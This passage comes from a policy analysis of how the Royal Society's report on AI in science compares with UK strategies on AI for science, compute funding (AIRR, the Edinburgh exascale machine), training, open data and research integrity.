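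Her worry about opacity holds up better, although it mostly doesn't apply to mathematics. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Once they have, they can trust the proof even if no one can explain how the model found it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could learn from the result as well as trust it.

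Victoria Stodden of the University of Southern California had argued for something like this at the London forum in 2024. She said that as scientists become less able to explain discoveries, they should put more weight on whether results can be verified. But most of science has no equivalent of Lean. If researchers use a model to find a pattern in ultrasound scans that predicts premature birth, no program can confirm the finding from the text of the paper. Researchers have to scan more pregnant women and wait for the births. In those fields, a wrong answer that pleases researchers can survive for years, as Noble fears.

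The second part of her concern, about who does the thinking, now faces mathematicians and computer scientists. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and named, and each author may submit at most five. Even with that limit, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the last two conferences.

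The committee asks for less than Noble does. It allows authors to use AI, so someone could meet the requirement by studying a proof that a model found and explaining it well on video, without having had any ideas of their own. But a conference can check whether an author understands a paper, while it has no good way to check who came up with the ideas. If Noble wants journals to protect human thinking, a test of understanding is probably the most they can enforce.

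Brief searches found no statement on AI from Noble in the later months of 2026, either on the mathematical results or on the open letter that Fellows sent to Nurse in September. She still holds office at the Society and could yet comment. On 1 December the Society announced that the Indian geneticist Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan would become Foreign Secretary alongside her, and Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Scientist Makes History With Appointment to UK's Royal Society* (2026) gives 2028 as the end of her term.

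## How do the recommendations compare with UK policy on AI for science and compute?

The best evidence that the report influenced UK policy is one sentence in the foreword to *AI for Scientific Innovation*, the 2025 AI strategy of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC). STFC runs the country's large research facilities and is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. The foreword describes the strategy as "in part a response" to the Royal Society's report, UKRI's *Transforming our world with AI* from 2021, and the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

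STFC doesn't say which parts of the strategy respond to which document. Its only acknowledged borrowing from the Society's report is an optimistic quotation about AI's potential to transform the "nature and methods of scientific inquiry". The strategy then lists what AI could do for STFC's own facilities, such as controlling instruments and speeding up simulations.

STFC's strategy also covers concerns the Society raised. STFC plans to build explainability, reproducibility, safety and sustainability into its training and decisions, and to consider the environmental impact of using AI as well as the financial cost. It wants scientists who are not AI specialists to learn enough to decide sensibly whether to adopt it, which is very close to what the Society asked of universities and training centres. But these ideas were already circulating. The Society cites a 2021 UKRI document when it mentions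 that institutions could sponsor access to supercomputers, and STFC lists the same document beside the Society's report.

STFC also gives an example that runs counter to the Society's picture of powerful but opaque models. Physicists at ATLAS, one of the experiments on CERN's Large Hadron Collider, use neural networks to work out what produced a spray of particles. According to STFC, the newest networks have made this two to three times as efficient, which is statistically like running the collider for six times as long, and they also allow better explanations. Physicists have the advantage of being able to check a network's output against older methods and well-tested theory, which someone studying a rare disease usually can't do.

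The strategy has no budget. STFC promised a delivery plan within six months of adopting the strategy, and that plan would better show whether the report changed what anyone does.

### Policies that don't cite the report

The main UK policy on the subject is the *AI for Science Strategy*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 20 November 2025. It directs up to £137 million to AI for science. The strategy does not mention the Royal Society's report in its text or its 22 footnotes.

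DSIT drew on some of the same sources, though. Like the Society, it cites a 2023 book on AI in science from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both also cite the Technopolis and Turing Institute review, the Society to show that access to compute is unequal and DSIT to show that universities are short of technical staff. DSIT's footnotes also cite the Google DeepMind essay that mentions the Society. Given these shared sources, the two could easily have arrived at similar policies independently.

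The report may still have reached DSIT without being cited. Officials read many documents that they don't cite, and an expert group gave the department independent advice on the strategy, according to DSIT's *AI for Science Strategy Expert Group* (2025).

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, makes 50 recommendations and cites the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, but not the Royal Society. UKRI's *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework* (2026) doesn't mention *Science in the age of AI* either. UKRI's announcement described the framework as building on the 2021 document.

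The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose: Accelerating UK Science in the Age of AI* has a similar title to the Society's report, so anyone searching for references to the Society's report is likely to find it by mistake. "The age of AI" is a popular phrase, so the similar title isn't evidence of the Society's influence. The institute calls Clifford's plan "an excellent foundation upon which to build".

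Senior leaders at 14 universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, had signed *AI for Science Strategy: UK universities' joint statement* by April 2026. They expect universities to provide training in AI methods, encourage work across disciplines, improve technical careers and promote data standards. The Society recommended much the same role for universities, but the statement is a response to DSIT and doesn't mention the Society's report. It also contains no measurable commitments. Of the policy documents compared here, only STFC's acknowledges the report, though there may be a parliamentary paper that cites it.

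### Compute since 2023

The government's compute plans predate the report. In March 2023 the Conservative government announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers for researchers. *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology trade body techUK, traces the AIRR to an earlier review of the country's computing needs. By the summer of 2024 the AIRR had received £300 million, and ministers had promised another £500 million, according to Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment*.

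The newly elected Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans at the start of August 2024, less than ten weeks after the Society had asked governments to improve access to AI infrastructure. Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024) breaks this down into £800 million for the exascale machine planned for the University of Edinburgh and the £500 million for the AIRR. DSIT said the previous government had never allocated the money.

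Edinburgh had already put up a £31 million building for the machine. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) asked for a long-term plan that would survive changes of government. A search found no public response from the Royal Society, though the search may have missed one.

The most useful comment came from John Womersley, a former head of STFC who was advising Edinburgh. In Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment*, he regretted the cancellation but warned against spending too much on the largest machines. He said that for every problem that needs one, ten need a tenth of the power and a hundred need a hundredth. The Society's report could have used an argument like this in its case for wider access.

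The government restored the funding in stages. In January 2025 Clifford recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and DSIT agreed the same day. In his footnotes, he assumed that each pound would buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so a twentyfold expansion would need only about two and a half times the money. He also assumed, however, that AI's computing requirements would keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. Clifford described the expansion as running "to stand still", but on his figures public researchers would fall far behind.

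The 2025 Spending Review then restored a national supercomputer to Edinburgh, and Times Higher Education reported that the university welcomed the reversal. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put the whole programme at up to £2 billion by 2030, including up to £750 million for Edinburgh and more than £1 billion for the AIRR. The AIRR's capacity should rise from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS, a measure of computing speed.

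Isambard-AI, the AIRR's largest machine, formally opened in Bristol the same month. Together with Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, it represents £300 million of investment. The AIRR had received that amount before the cuts, so Labour ministers seem to have opened capacity that their predecessors funded.

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) reported that the government had set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing and would make the Cambridge site six times as powerful by the spring. UKRI puts the cost of the Cambridge upgrade at £36 million. It has also committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, though the three investments highlighted in its announcement, worth up to £423 million in total, had already been announced.

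On the Roadmap's timetable, most of the AIRR's growth will come after 2026, because about £750 million of the spending belongs to a phase that starts in 2027. DSIT extended the life of Archer2, the existing national supercomputer at Edinburgh, to November 2026 and planned to switch on its replacement in early 2027, which leaves a gap unless Archer2 is extended again.

Nothing in this history suggests that the report shaped UK compute policy. Its main effect in 2024 was evidently not enough to save £1.3 billion in funding, and the later plans came from Clifford and the review before him. Noble said in May 2026 that access had improved, and she was right not to claim credit.

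### Who gets the processors?

The Society wanted compute to reach more disciplines and more researchers outside industry, but ministers have been keener to concentrate it. Clifford warned that "spreading large amounts of compute thinly will have little impact", and one of the Roadmap's principles for the AIRR is "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone can apply, but projects with the most credible plans and the clearest outcomes get priority.

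DSIT awards computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, or about 2,190 hours, would therefore keep about five processors running continuously.

| AIRR route in the 2025 strategy | GPU-hours | Period | Processors running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gateway", for small projects | up to 10,000 | 3 months | about 5 |
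| Calls in the priority fields | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | about 46 to 228 |
| "System takeover", for national missions | up to 1,400,000 | 2 weeks | about 4,170 |

Five processors are more useful to a newcomer than they sound, because researchers don't have to run them continuously. The same award would cover 40 processors for about ten days, which should be enough to adapt an existing model to a new collection of scans, or to find out that the idea doesn't work. A team at Oxford is using an award of this size in its research on cancer vaccines.

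A team training a large model from scratch has a different problem, because it needs many processors working together. The takeover route offers only 1.4 times as many hours as the biggest ordinary award, but on far more processors at once. A job that takes two weeks through the takeover route would take more than eight months on 228 processors.

A takeover occupies about 80% of the capacity for a fortnight, enough hours to cover 140 Gateway awards. If Womersley is right about how many problems are small, that is a large loss for other users. However, one large model can also spread access if other scientists can reuse it. Cambridge researchers are using public compute to develop MACE, a general model of how materials behave, which saves other groups from training their own.

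This only works if the team releases the model. The strategy doesn't make release a condition of large awards, though UKRI does expect "new models released" from public infrastructure by 2031. Requiring release in return for free computing would be a simple way to get some of the openness the Society wanted, and it would not need a new law.

DSIT has reserved the middle tier for five fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. The first broad call opened the day after the strategy came out, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Government launches AI for Science Strategy* (2025). The Society's case studies on materials and rare diseases fit the five fields, but its third, on climate science, does not. Climate scientists can still apply through Gateway, and UKRI says it will invest in environmental science and other promising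 areas too.

DSIT reasons that the UK cannot lead in everything and that quick successes in a few fields will give other fields something to copy. Concentrating on a few fields is a sensible way to spend £137 million, which wouldn't go far if split among every science department in the country. It is a less convincing way to ration the AIRR, since a good ecology project needs processors as much as a good fusion project does.

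The UK plans do not include a CERN for AI. Their nearest equivalent is UK membership of EuroHPC, a European partnership that shares supercomputers. The EU's RAISE programme is much closer to the idea.

### Training, openness and integrity

The table compares each recommendation with DSIT's strategy. It records resemblances, not influence.

| Royal Society recommendation | Closest match in the strategy | Main difference |
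|---|---|---|
| Access to AI infrastructure | More public compute, data stores next to the supercomputers, secure access to health data | Priority for five fields |
| Usable tools and training | At least 1,000 new doctoral researchers, fellowships, better technical careers | No target for training existing scientists |
| Open science | Data standards for UKRI facilities by 2030, pilots to collect negative results, shared benchmarks | No mandate for industry and no reproducibility checklists |
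| Oversight and ethics | Existing integrity framework, research on how AI changes science | No lists of risks for each field |

UK policy matches the report's recommendations most closely on training. DSIT aims to start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI and its scientific uses over five years, and says AI should become as basic a part of scientific education as statistics. It also promises better careers for the software engineers and data specialists whom research teams struggle to keep. However, most working scientists already have doctorates, and DSIT offers them a range of courses but sets no target for this training.

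*Developing AI skills in the UKRI-supported community* (Stanfield, Nelles and Vorley, September 2026) identified gaps in basic AI literacy, in applying AI within particular disciplines and in using it responsibly. Like the Royal Society's report, it relied on interviews and workshops.

DSIT goes further than the Society on data from public facilities. UKRI is to make sure its facilities store all relevant and useful data from every experiment by 2030, in a form that meets the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). The Society recommended teaching these principles but set no deadline. FAIR data are not necessarily open, though, because a laboratory can follow the principles and still restrict who sees its data.

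DSIT also seems undecided about openness. It calls good datasets "internationally important strategic assets", which suggests it may not plan to share them freely. Yet its main example of a good dataset is the Protein Data Bank, the open archive used to train AlphaFold, to which researchers around the world had contributed 172,816 structures by 2020. If British scientists had kept their structures as a national asset, and others had done the same, AlphaFold might not exist.

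The Society and DSIT both want scientists to share failed experiments, but for different reasons. The Society wanted researchers to get credit for reporting them. DSIT wants the results as training data, because a model trained only on successes gives misleading predictions about what works, and UKRI will run three to five pilots to collect them. Clifford suggested that the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise for judging university research, could give more recognition to valuable datasets, which is closer to the Society's reasoning. That could matter more than the pilots, since universities take the exercise very seriously.

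The biggest gap concerns companies. The Society's report raised the possibility of a mandate, but DSIT proposes only to "seek agreements" that would let researchers use companies' negative data, for instance in pharmaceuticals. That is closer to the Society's press release, which also referred to agreements. Ministers have an obvious reason to avoid a mandate, since they are trying to attract AI companies and are unlikely to start by demanding their training data. The Roadmap lists partnerships with Anthropic and Cohere that are meant to give the UK a "stake" in frontier AI.

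DSIT recognises the Society's concern about integrity. It says scientists will have to adapt to tools that "hallucinate or make errors", and relies on the existing national framework for research integrity to deal with this. That framework sets principles for all research, but reviewers of machine-learning papers also need to know what to check, and the Society's suggested checklists would have helped them.

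DSIT is more specific about the most autonomous systems. It plans a framework for the safe use of AI that carries out research from start to finish, which will also cover biological security risks. It will also fund laboratories where AI chooses the experiments and robots perform them. These laboratories could help with the Society's complaint about poor documentation, because a robot can record every step and failure.

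DSIT is also paying for some of the evidence that the Society lacked. The UK Metascience Unit, which DSIT runs with UKRI to study how research works, has funded 18 early-career fellows to study AI's effects on science and will survey UK researchers about their use of it. The survey should show how far AI has spread in each field, but not how many of the results are wrong, because researchers can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Somebody would have to try to repeat the work in a sample of published papers to find that out.
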